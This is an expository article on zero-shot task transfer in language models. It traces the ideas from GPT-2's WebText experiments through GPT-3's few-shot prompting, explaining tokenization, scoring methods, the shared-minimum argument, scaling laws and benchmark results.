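# Zero-shot task transfer from language modelling, from GPT-2 to few-shot prompting and instruction tuning

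## What does it mean for a language model to perform a task zero-shot?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Zero-shot task transfer means using such a model for a task it was not specifically trained to do, such as translation or summarising. The user states the task in words and takes the model's continuation as the answer. OpenAI drew attention to this ability in 2019 with GPT-2, which had limited ability at several such tasks although it had been trained only to predict web text. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, made the ability useful, mostly when the input included worked examples. From 2021 on, further training on written instructions made those examples less necessary. Researchers still disagree about how much models learn tasks from the input and how much they recognise tasks,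 or even test questions, from their training text.

### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. GPT-2's method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, ending with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Because single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the tokens can represent any string, so the model can assign a probability to any text.

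The probability of a whole text comes from the chain rule. For a text of tokens s₁ to sₙ,

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

This identity is exact. It lets a network that outputs only a distribution over the next token score a complete text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and write a text by repeatedly choosing a token and appending it. The network can also score any ending given any beginning. For example, suppose the French phrase "loutre de mer" (sea otter) follows some English text, and each word is one token. If the model gives "loutre" a probability of 0.5, then "de" 0.9 and "mer" 0.8, the probability of the phrase is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

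Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next in a large, general body of text becomes more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the next token. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the weights further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. When GPT-3 appeared, this was the standard way to get a model to do a particular task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, put the typical requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task.

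A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects only the text it is part of. *How models are made*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, lists among common misunderstandings the belief that a good prompt teaches the model something for the next session.

To compare models, researchers use benchmarks: fixed sets of test items with reference answers and a rule for scoring.

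### How a task becomes text

A system built for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system must also take the task into account, because the same English paragraph might need to be translated or summarized. Radford, Wu and colleagues therefore write in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, that a general system should model p(output | input, task). Some earlier systems built the task into the network, with a separate encoder and decoder for each task. Radford and colleagues instead followed 2018 work by McCann and others in writing the task as text. A translation example becomes the sequence "translate to french", then the English text, then the French text. When the task, input and output are one sequence of tokens, p(output | input, task) is the probability of an ending given a beginning,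 which a language model already computes.

The same approach works for many tasks. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a training text that asks for a German translation of "I love baseball" and continues with "Ich liebe Baseball". Its example for sentiment classification is a text that asks about the sentiment of a sentence, gives a sentence about a brand of sweets making people happy, and ends with "Positive". To predict the last words of such texts well, a model has to do the task, or something that looks like doing it. Web text rarely sets out tasks this clearly, but it does contain rough equivalents. In GPT-2's training data, Radford and colleagues found a man complaining about the word "perfume" and adding that the French "parfum" sounds better.

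Radford and colleagues also argue that text prediction can teach such tasks in principle. Supervised training scores a model only on the output tokens, while pretraining on the same sequences scores it on every token, including the outputs. A model that predicts every token as well as possible therefore predicts the outputs as well as possible, so the optimum of the pretraining problem is also an optimum of the supervised one. The argument doesn't establish how hard that optimum is to reach. In preliminary experiments on neatly formatted tasks, sufficiently large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision. Radford and colleagues called it "speculation" that this would also work on ordinary web text, and they built GPT-2 to test it.

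### One translation, posed four ways

Brown and colleagues use a toy problem, translating the English word "cheese" into French, to contrast fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt. The example has since become a common illustration, and lecture slides at the University of Edinburgh reuse it.

| Setting | What the model receives | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Many training pairs (sea otter => loutre de mer; peppermint => menthe poivrée; and so on), with weight updates along the way. Afterwards: "cheese =>" | Yes |
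| Zero-shot | "Translate English to French: cheese =>" | No |
| One-shot | "Translate English to French: sea otter => loutre de mer, cheese =>" | No |
| Few-shot | The same instruction, several such pairs, then "cheese =>" | No |

In the actual prompts each pair stands on its own line. The continuation everyone hopes for is "fromage".

In the fine-tuning row, training on the pair "sea otter" and "loutre de mer" makes a lasting change to the model's weights. In the one-shot and few-shot rows, the same pair is a demonstration, a worked example placed before the question in the prompt. It affects the answer only because the model conditions on all preceding text. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning.

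A single demonstration also settles most of what the zero-shot prompt leaves unclear, such as what the arrow means and whether the answer should be a bare noun, a noun with its article or a full sentence. Brown and colleagues concede that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard" even for people. Their example is a request for a table of world records for the 200m dash, which does not specify the columns. A model may therefore score poorly zero-shot because it cannot do the task or because the prompt did not specify the task clearly, and the score alone does not show which.

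### Reading off and scoring an answer

There are two ways to get an answer from a next-token distribution. The first is to have the model generate text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Brown and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step (four, in their case) and returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers also have to decide where the answer ends. For translation, Radford and colleagues took the first sentence that GPT-2 generated.

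The other way is to rank candidate answers. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator computes the probability of each answer as a continuation of the prompt and picks the most probable. This penalizes long answers, because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below one. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.3 and a four-token answer has 0.7 at each token. The long answer loses with a total of 0.24, though each of its tokens is far more probable. Brown and colleagues therefore compared probability per token on most tasks. On three datasets they instead divided the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which discounts phrases that are common anyway. They chose this because it raised scores on development data.

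In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) point out another flaw in ranking. A model may spread probability over many ways of saying yes, leaving the literal string "yes" with less than it should have. They addressed this by listing the permitted answers in the prompt. Ranking is also more forgiving than generation, because the model cannot go off topic or answer in the wrong format, and blind guessing gets half of all evenly balanced yes/no questions right. So ranked and generated scores on the same material are not comparable.

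Some generated answers need only an exact match with the reference. For the rest, and for language modelling itself, four measures recur:

- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (or per word) of a text; a model torn evenly between 20 options at every step scores 20, and lower is better.
- F1, for question answering, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the words that the answer shares with the reference.
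- BLEU, for translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short; it runs from 0 to 100.
- ROUGE, for summaries, measures the overlap in words, word pairs or longer subsequences between the output and a reference summary.

The last three reward shared wording, so a correct paraphrase can score badly.

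### The senses of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot" is older than GPT-2 and originally had little to do with prompts. In late-2000s machine learning, "zero-shot learning" meant recognising classes absent from the training data. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, describe that setting as having labelled training data plus descriptive features for each class. For example, a classifier trained on some bird species and lists of their attributes might have to perform the same task, naming the bird, for another species using only that species' attributes.

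Mehta and Harchaoui say zero-shot learning moved from unseen classes to unseen tasks in 2021, when OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, raised zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet image benchmark from 11.5% to 76.2%. But Radford and colleagues had already used "zero-shot" for whole text tasks in 2019, meaning that they changed neither the model's weights nor its architecture. The prompt could still include examples. GPT-2's translation prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, and its question-answering prompt contained sample questions with answers.

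Brown and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-2, clarified the terminology in the first footnote of the GPT-3 paper. They call "zero-shot transfer" potentially ambiguous, since a method without weight updates that still supplies demonstrations "is not truly learning from zero examples". They instead define the terms by the number of demonstrations, using zero-shot for none, one-shot for one and few-shot for several. By that definition GPT-2's translation test was few-shot, so its scores are not directly comparable with GPT-3's zero-shot scores. They also intend the new terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

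Counting demonstrations became the usual convention for language models; course notes from Stanford University define the three settings only by the number of examples. But papers on instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, add a condition. Wei and colleagues updated the model's weights on dozens of datasets before testing, so they could not claim "no weight updates" without qualification. They required that the tuning data include no dataset of the same task type as the test. A model tested on translation, for instance, must not have been tuned on translation. Their "zero-shot" thus means no demonstrations and a type of task that the model did not see during tuning, though it may have seen it in pretraining.

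Usage has not settled since. *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether language models can generalise to the number zero, uses "few-shot" for a small number of *training* samples that contain a zero, such as 64, or 0.64% of the training data. Those samples change the weights, which Brown and colleagues ruled out. In *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) instead use the term "any-task inference". It requires only a procedure that takes any pair of input and task and returns a distribution over outputs, which is p(output | input, task) again. This definition is clean, but it leaves out most of what made GPT-2 interesting, since a model that does terribly on every task can still qualify.

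None of these definitions limits what the pretraining data may contain, and this has become the main objection to the term "zero-shot". Image recognition researchers met the problem first. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) points out that supposedly unseen classes may be present in the data used to pretrain the image encoder, and that their presence affects the score. The proposed solution, restated in *Zero-Shot Learning from scratch (ZFS)* (2020), was to forbid weights that carry information from outside the training portion of the dataset being tested, a rule no pretrained language model could meet. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that models trained on captioned images are significantly less accurate on concepts that never occur in the pretraining data than on those that do, and that the gap is widest when the comparison is with very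 frequent concepts.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, extend the complaint to language models. With training corpora this large, they write, many zero-shot tasks are "basically interpolations of the training distribution", and it is unclear what would count as genuinely zero-shot. They say this in passing and offer no measurements of language models. They also have a contrast to draw, since their own vision model learned from 868 hours of video recorded by cameras on young children's heads. (That model in turn needs a hand-designed procedure for each task, which they class as an instruction.)

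Still, the point seems right, though limited. The GPT-3 definition describes the prompt, so anyone can check it by reading the prompt, but it doesn't measure novelty. "Cheese" and "fromage" must appear together on many web pages, so a model that completes the zero-shot prompt correctly meets the definition but may only have recalled a pair it had often seen. A phrase that no web page translates would be a harder test, but someone would have to search the training data to confirm that no translation appears there.

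## What did GPT-2 test, and what did it find?

In 2018, researchers who wanted a system to answer questions or classify reviews normally collected labelled examples of that task and trained the system on them, using unlabelled text as a supplement. That year, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task, and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets.

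There was also a theoretical reason to think labels would stay necessary. In *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning*, Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015) blamed the weak record of learning without labels on its objectives, which "may be unrelated to the supervised task of interest". For example, a network can get better at predicting the text of film reviews by learning spelling, grammar and the names of actors, and nothing in the objective singles out whether the reviewer liked the film.

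### Hints that labels might be unnecessary

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network for a month to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They found that the value of one of its 4,096 internal units tracked the sentiment of the text so far. That unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together and 94.09% for the best system of the time. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with roughly the same tone.

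They used labelled reviews to find the unit and to set the threshold between positive and negative, so this was not quite classification without labels. What the network learned depended heavily on its training text. It did poorly at judging whether two image descriptions had similar meanings, probably because it was trained only on product reviews.

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, did without labelled answers altogether. They used the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. One of its sentences is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the question is what "it" means. Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and had language models score the two results. Their better method, partial scoring, compares only the probability of the words after the candidate:

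P("is too big" | "… because the trophy") against P("is too big" | "… because the suitcase")

Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence, including the candidate noun. It can therefore favour a noun just because it was more likely at that point, before the model has processed the words that decide the answer. A single word-level model got 56.4% right with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring. An ensemble of 14 models got 63.7%. Guessing gives 50%, and the previous best system, which used supervised training and several knowledge bases, got 52.8%.

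Part of the gain came from tailoring the training text to the test. Trinh and Le selected nearly a million web documents that shared word sequences with the test questions (though not the answers). A single model trained on these documents got 62.6%, more than an ensemble of ten models trained on other text.

In the GPT paper, Radford and colleagues also tried their model on several tasks before any fine-tuning. To classify a sentence's sentiment, they appended "very" and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. For school exam questions, they picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, given the passage and the question. To resolve pronouns, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate and scored the words that followed, much as Trinh and Le had. Performance rose steadily during pretraining, although the model trained only on books.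 They hypothesized that the network learns such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. But this was a side analysis, meant to explain why pretraining helped fine-tuning.

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) used labelled data to train one network on ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, with no task-specific components. They rewrote each task's examples as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context was the English sentence.

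Training one network on several tasks lowered its German translation score to 16.1 BLEU, from 25.5 when it trained on that task alone. But sharing the network raised the F1 score from 15.6 to 28.0 on a test of extracting relations between entities, where the relation types were new to the network. The wording of the questions was somewhat flexible. When McCann and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry" in the sentiment question after training, accuracy dropped only a little. Training used about 1.9 million labelled examples.

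In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues adopted the idea of stating tasks in text but looked for another source of examples. They reasoned that when a system is meant to generalise to new tasks, each labelled dataset is in effect one training example. Machine learning systems of the time needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well, but the two most ambitious multitask projects had 10 and 17 datasets. Building hundreds more by hand looked impractical, so the researchers turned to tasks that people had already demonstrated unintentionally on web pages.

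### The shared-minimum argument

Their theoretical case starts from sequences like McCann's, each containing a task description, an input and an output. Let s be any beginning of such a sequence. Let p\*(w | s) be the true probability that token w comes next, and p(w | s) the model's estimate. The model's average loss at that point splits into two parts:

−Σ p\*(w | s) log p(w | s) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

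The entropy H(p\*) measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The divergence KL(p\* ‖ p) is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

Pretraining counts this loss at every position, while supervised training counts it only in the output. A model that matches p\* everywhere brings every divergence to zero, so it minimises both totals. A model can also minimise the supervised total alone, by predicting outputs perfectly and inputs badly. In this setting, which Radford and colleagues called "slightly toy", the supervised task is part of the unsupervised one, so they thought they had sidestepped the worry about unrelated objectives.

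The argument is correct, but it assumes a network large enough to represent p\*. A smaller network has to trade accuracy at some positions for accuracy at others, and the two objectives can favour different trade-offs. Suppose a 1,000-token article ends with a one-token answer to a yes/no question. Lowering the loss by 0.01 per token across the article reduces the total loss by 10. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 100% reduces it by 0.69. Pretraining would favour the first improvement, but supervised training would count only the second. The argument also assumes that training reaches the minimum, and GPT-2's training did not, since its perplexity on held-out text was still improving with more training.

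The argument also depends on the training text. The minimum determines the model's predictions only after beginnings that occur in that text. The 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* draws the same distinction for real corpora. If the corpus contains nothing like a given prompt, the loss on the answer is a generalisation loss, which often depends on factors beyond the training loss, such as model size. Also, p\* describes what people write, whether or not it is true. If web pages usually follow a question with a wrong answer, a perfect language model gives that answer a high probability. This is probably the most serious limit of the argument, because larger networks and longer training don't remove it.

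Real models only come near the minimum, so it also matters how much a small remaining error hurts. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, worked this out for text classification. They treat classification as sentence completion: put "This movie is" after a film review, then compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". A task counts as "natural" if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities separates the classes well. For such tasks they proved that

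classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the gap between the model's average prediction loss and the lowest possible loss, and τ is the classification loss that would remain even with the true probabilities. B is a limit on the weight given to any one word. It can be small when the words that distinguish the classes are likely to come next, and a good prompt helps make them likely. γ is roughly the share of the training text that resembles the task's inputs.

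The theorem shows that a nearly optimal language model is useful for these tasks, but the guarantee can be very weak. Because of the square root, ε must fall fourfold to halve the second term. With τ = 0, B = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, the bound is about 4.5. By comparison, a classifier that ignores the text has a loss of 1 under the hinge loss, a common measure. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on the task's own inputs. Saunshi and colleagues expect errors to be more evenly spread in practice, and they prove a tighter bound for that situation.

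The theorem also doesn't guarantee correct zero-shot answers, since someone still needs labelled examples to find the right weights for the next-word probabilities. In tests on the smallest GPT-2 model, Saunshi and colleagues fitted a classifier to the probabilities of about 30 relevant words. It classified 82.6% of film-review sentences correctly, or 85.4% with a prompt added after each sentence. Fine-tuning the whole network without a prompt achieved 91.4%. Much of the information about sentiment was therefore already in the next-word probabilities, but a user who only reads off the most likely word may not get it.

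Pretraining loss also doesn't determine how well a model does on tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same loss can perform differently, especially near the optimum, and that larger models do better than smaller ones at equal loss. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports cases where pretraining makes later performance worse in models of chemical formulas.

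### WebText and the four models

Radford and colleagues could only find out whether ordinary text contains enough demonstrations by training on a lot of it. Most earlier language models had learned from one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, offered far more variety, but many of its pages were unintelligible. Trinh and Le had got their best results by training on the Common Crawl pages most similar to their test questions. Radford and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it meant deciding in advance which tasks the model would face.

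The GPT-2 researchers relied on Reddit users to filter web pages for their training dataset, WebText. They collected the pages behind all outbound Reddit links that had received at least 3 karma, a measure of other users' approval. This gave 45 million links. After they removed duplicates, cleaned the text and excluded links created after December 2017, slightly over 8 million documents remained, or 40 GB of text. They also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have complicated the results.

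To show that WebText contains demonstrations of translation, the GPT-2 paper prints several passages containing both French and English. In one, a news article quotes a Canadian politician's French post and adds an English translation. Another translates the patent notice "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" into English. A third contains bad French, giving "As-tu aller au cinéma?" for "Did you go to the movies?" instead of "Es-tu allé au cinéma ?". A perfect model of WebText would reproduce mistakes like this as often as they appear in the dataset.

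Radford and colleagues trained four models on this data, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. All four are Transformers, networks in which the computation at each position can draw directly on every earlier position. They handle up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The smallest is the same size as the original GPT. Radford and colleagues call only the largest model "GPT-2".

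### Predicting other kinds of text

GPT-2 was first tested on language modelling, the task it was trained for, using eight standard datasets. It beat the best published results on seven of them without training on any of the eight. Its perplexity was 35.8 on Penn Treebank, where the previous record was 46.5, and 18.3 on WikiText-2, where the record was 39.1. Both datasets have only 1 to 2 million tokens of training text, so specialised models had little to learn from. GPT-2 did much worse than the record on the One Billion Word Benchmark (42.2 against 21.8), which has the most training text of the eight. The benchmark's sentences are also shuffled, which removes any connection between one sentence and the next.

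Before scoring, Radford and colleagues undid some of the datasets' odd formatting, such as punctuation separated from words, which improved perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The results are still impressive, but they mostly show transfer to new kinds of text, because the task was the same as in training.

Two of the eight datasets come closer to posing a new task. In the Children's Book Test, the model has to choose a missing word from ten options. GPT-2 chose correctly for 93.3% of common nouns, close to the 96% that OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives for people. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and the passages were chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 cut the perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6, but at first it predicted the exact word only 52.7% of the time.

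Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong predictions could continue the sentence but could not end it. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the next word had to be the last one. When they excluded very common function words from the answers, as a rough way of adding that information, accuracy rose to 63.2%. Without this filter, GPT-2 would have fallen short of the previous record of 59.2%. (People get over 95%.) So some of the errors came from how the task was specified rather than from a lack of ability.

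### Answering, summarising and translating

The remaining tests required GPT-2 to do something clearly different from continuing an article. The last column of the table shows whether the prompt also contained worked examples.

| Test | Measure | GPT-2 | Comparison | Examples in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Accuracy | 70.7% | 50% by guessing; 63.7% previous best | No |
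| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | F1 | 55 | Close to 89 for the best trained system | Earlier questions and answers about the same document |
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | Average ROUGE | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences; 32.8 for the best system | No |
| English to French | BLEU | 5 | Slightly more for word-by-word substitution | Yes |
| French to English | BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations | Yes |
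| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Exact match | 4.1% | 1.0% for a trivial baseline; 30 to 50% for systems that search documents | Yes |

GPT-2's clearest success appears to be on the Winograd test, but the test has only 273 questions. GPT-2 answered 193 correctly and Trinh and Le's ensemble 174, and the margin of error on GPT-2's score is about five percentage points either way. Radford and colleagues recommend reading the result alongside Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), who warn in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that the test has structural regularities and that its questions vary in difficulty. Three months after GPT-2, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, fine-tuned BERT, a Google model pretrained to fill in missing words, on similar pronoun problems. It scored 72.5%, only five more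 correct answers than GPT-2, which had not been fine-tuned on such problems.

CoQA consists of conversations about a document, where a question such as "Why?" may make sense only after the earlier ones. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the document, the conversation so far and a final "A:", then took the most probable token at each step. GPT-2 scored 55 F1, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. This result is the best evidence in the paper that a language model can compete with supervised systems on a practical task, although the earlier answers in the conversation showed the model what kind of answer to give.

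GPT-2's answers also suggested that it used some shallow methods, such as often answering a "who" question with a name from the document. In one printed example, the article says that a woman lives in Sweden, but GPT-2 gave her home as Stockholm. In another, when asked whether the people carrying the Olympic torch climbed any mountains, GPT-2 answered "Everest". This was informative and correct, but it shared no words with the reference answers, "yes" and "unknown".

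To get summaries from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after a news article. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often put it before a short summary of their own post. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens, each picked at random from the two most likely, and the researchers used the first three sentences of this output as the summary. The results read like summaries, but they concentrated on the end of the article and confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. Their average score was barely above that of three sentences picked at random from the article, and their score for matching word pairs was slightly lower (8.3 against 8.6). Copying the article's first three sentences gave an average score of 31.6.

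As a control in the same test, Radford and colleagues left out "TL;DR:". The average score fell by 6.4 points to 15.0, well below the score for random sentences, presumably because GPT-2 just continued the article. The article was the same in both cases, so the hint must have caused the difference. This shows that a few characters of ordinary text can steer a model towards a task, even one it does badly.

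The translation results surprised Radford and colleagues most, because they had tried to remove non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only about 10 MB of French in the 40 GB dataset. Earlier work on translation without paired sentences had used roughly 500 times as much. But detectors can miss French phrases inside English pages, and later work found many translations hidden in the training text of a much larger model.

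GPT-2 translated into English better than into French, where it often produced repetitive nonsense. It could rely on its command of English, but its fluency often hid mistakes. In one French test sentence, a man says that a free hernia operation would let him work again. In GPT-2's translation, the man has been promised an "operation gratuity" that "would not allow him to travel". The model seems to have chosen English words that look like "gratuite" (free) and "travailler" (to work).

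GPT-2 had to answer factual questions from its weights, without a document to consult. It named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* with 83.4% probability, but when asked which state borders Montana to the west, it wrongly answered Montana. Its probabilities were still informative. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time. The questions are also hard for people. Alec Radford, who had thought himself good at trivia, got 14 of 100 right under the same conditions.

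The translation and factual-question results are few-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definition. Radford and colleagues included examples in the prompts to help GPT-2 infer the task and the expected style of answer. They don't report how many examples they used or how GPT-2 scored without them, so readers can't tell how much either score depended on them. The summarization and Winograd results are zero-shot in the stricter sense of using no examples. The team also checked WebText for test material and found that overlap gave small but consistent benefits.

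### How much model size mattered

Radford and colleagues compared four models of different sizes trained on the same text, and the larger ones generally did better. On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where". GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest model. The researchers concluded that language models begin to beat trivial baselines on question answering and translation only when they are large enough.

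*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in model size adds about the same amount to the score. The reported results fit this only roughly. On LAMBADA, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2% across the four models, a gain of about 6 points per doubling at first, then 4, then 3. On common nouns in the Children's Book Test, the largest model scored slightly lower than the one half its size. Four models covering a thirteenfold range in size are also limited evidence for extrapolation.

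Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's summaries "only rudimentary" by quantitative measures and its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" for practical applications. They added that it would undoubtedly do no better than chance on many practical tasks. But all four models still underfitted WebText, so there was more to learn from the data. OpenAI argued in its announcement that more computing power and data should improve performance further, because these tasks are a subset of language modelling.

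## How did GPT-3 turn this into few-shot prompting?

At the start of 2020, GPT-2 was still far behind systems trained for a single task. It scored 55 F1 on CoQA, the test built from conversations about a document, which was more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned system. It answered only about 4% of Natural Questions correctly. Brown and colleagues concluded that the approach needed "substantial improvement" to be practical. They kept GPT-2's method and made the model about a hundred times larger.

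### Why OpenAI expected size to help

The main reason came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on an extended version of WebText and measured the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. With enough data and training, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N roughly as

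L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. That sounds like very little, but it adds up. For a model of GPT-2's size the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which is a perplexity of 10. For 175 billion parameters it gives 1.60, a perplexity of 5.

This was an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had trained. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because their slopes can differ between experimental regimes. But when Brown and colleagues extended the related curve for computing power by two orders of magnitude, they found at most a slight departure from it.

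But a lower loss did not guarantee better answers. The GPT-3 team hypothesized that performing tasks from a prompt depends on skills stored in the weights, so this ability might improve with size too. Some researchers doubted that more scale was the way forward. Bisk and others had pointed to LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, where doubling model size had recently improved results by only 1.5 percentage points.

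### Eight models and three kinds of prompt

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" on its own usually means the largest. The architecture was almost the same as GPT-2's. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once, doubled to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 English words.

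The GPT-3 team trained each model on 300 billion tokens, mostly from Common Crawl, the web archive that the GPT-2 researchers had avoided. The team trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling WebText, Wikipedia and books, and kept mostly those, which helped cut 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. They added an expanded WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. About 7% of the words were in languages other than English. Some test material remained in the data, partly because a bug had interfered with its removal.

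The team tested every model on more than two dozen datasets in zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. In the few-shot setting, they used as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. For most tests, they drew these at random from the dataset's training portion for each question. They used 32 demonstrations per prompt for SuperGLUE (a collection of eight language-understanding tasks), 64 for TriviaQA and 100 for the word puzzles.

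When a dataset had a separate development set, the team tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the number that scored best. So the few-shot scores relied on more labelled data than any single prompt contained.

### Pretraining as the outer loop

Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as an example of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In their account, pretraining is an outer loop that changes the weights, and processing a single sequence of text is an inner loop that leaves them fixed.

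Suppose a training sequence contains a phrasebook with twenty entries, each an English phrase followed by its French translation. By the fifteenth entry, a network that uses the earlier entries will predict the French phrase better than one that ignores them. Pretraining therefore favours weights that exploit such patterns, although nobody labelled the phrasebook as a translation task. Web text contains many other repetitive passages, such as lists of sums or questions with answers, so pretraining also trains the network on many other small tasks.

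A few-shot prompt looks like one of these passages with the last answer missing. Only the inner loop, which Brown and colleagues call in-context learning, runs when someone uses the model.

This explains how a text predictor could come to use demonstrations, but not what it gets from them. If the network can already translate the phrases into French, the phrasebook's early entries might help only by showing that French comes next. The GPT-3 paper's terms are neutral on this point, but later definitions are often less careful. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) follows the GPT-3 paper but defines in-context learning as a way for models to "learn tasks given only a few examples".

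### Scores on existing tests

The table gives some of GPT-3's results from 2020. The last column gives the best result the team cited from another system, usually a fine-tuned one.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA (accuracy, %) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (accuracy, %) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
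| WebQuestions (accuracy, %) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| SuperGLUE, development data (average) | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 (test data) |

GPT-3 scored 26 points higher than GPT-2 on CoQA, even without demonstrations. On TriviaQA, it answered from its weights alone and beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

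Demonstrations helped much more on some tests than on others. They made almost no difference on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, but nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. If so, at least part of the gain came from showing the model how to answer, since 64 question-answer pairs can't contain the facts needed for the rest of the test.

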